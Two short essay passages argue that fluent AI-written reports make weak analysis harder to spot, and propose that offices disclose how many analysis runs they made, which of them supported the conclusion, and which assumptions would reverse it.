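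Fluent writing makes this worse. A long, polished report used to be weak evidence that somebody had spent weeks on the problem. An AI model can now write one in minutes, whether the analysis behind it is good or bad. *What if AI systems weren’t chatbots?* (2026) warns that overreliance on chatbots erodes users' skills, so people who rely on AI may also become worse at telling good analysis from bad.

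In a more useful disclosure, the office would state how many times it ran the analysis, how many runs supported the conclusion, which assumptions would reverse it and which official chose them. It would also state whether anyone had compared the method's earlier forecasts with events. GAO proposed something similar for simulations in 1987, without success. Someone with access to the logs and a reason to look for mistakes would still have to check that the disclosure is true.
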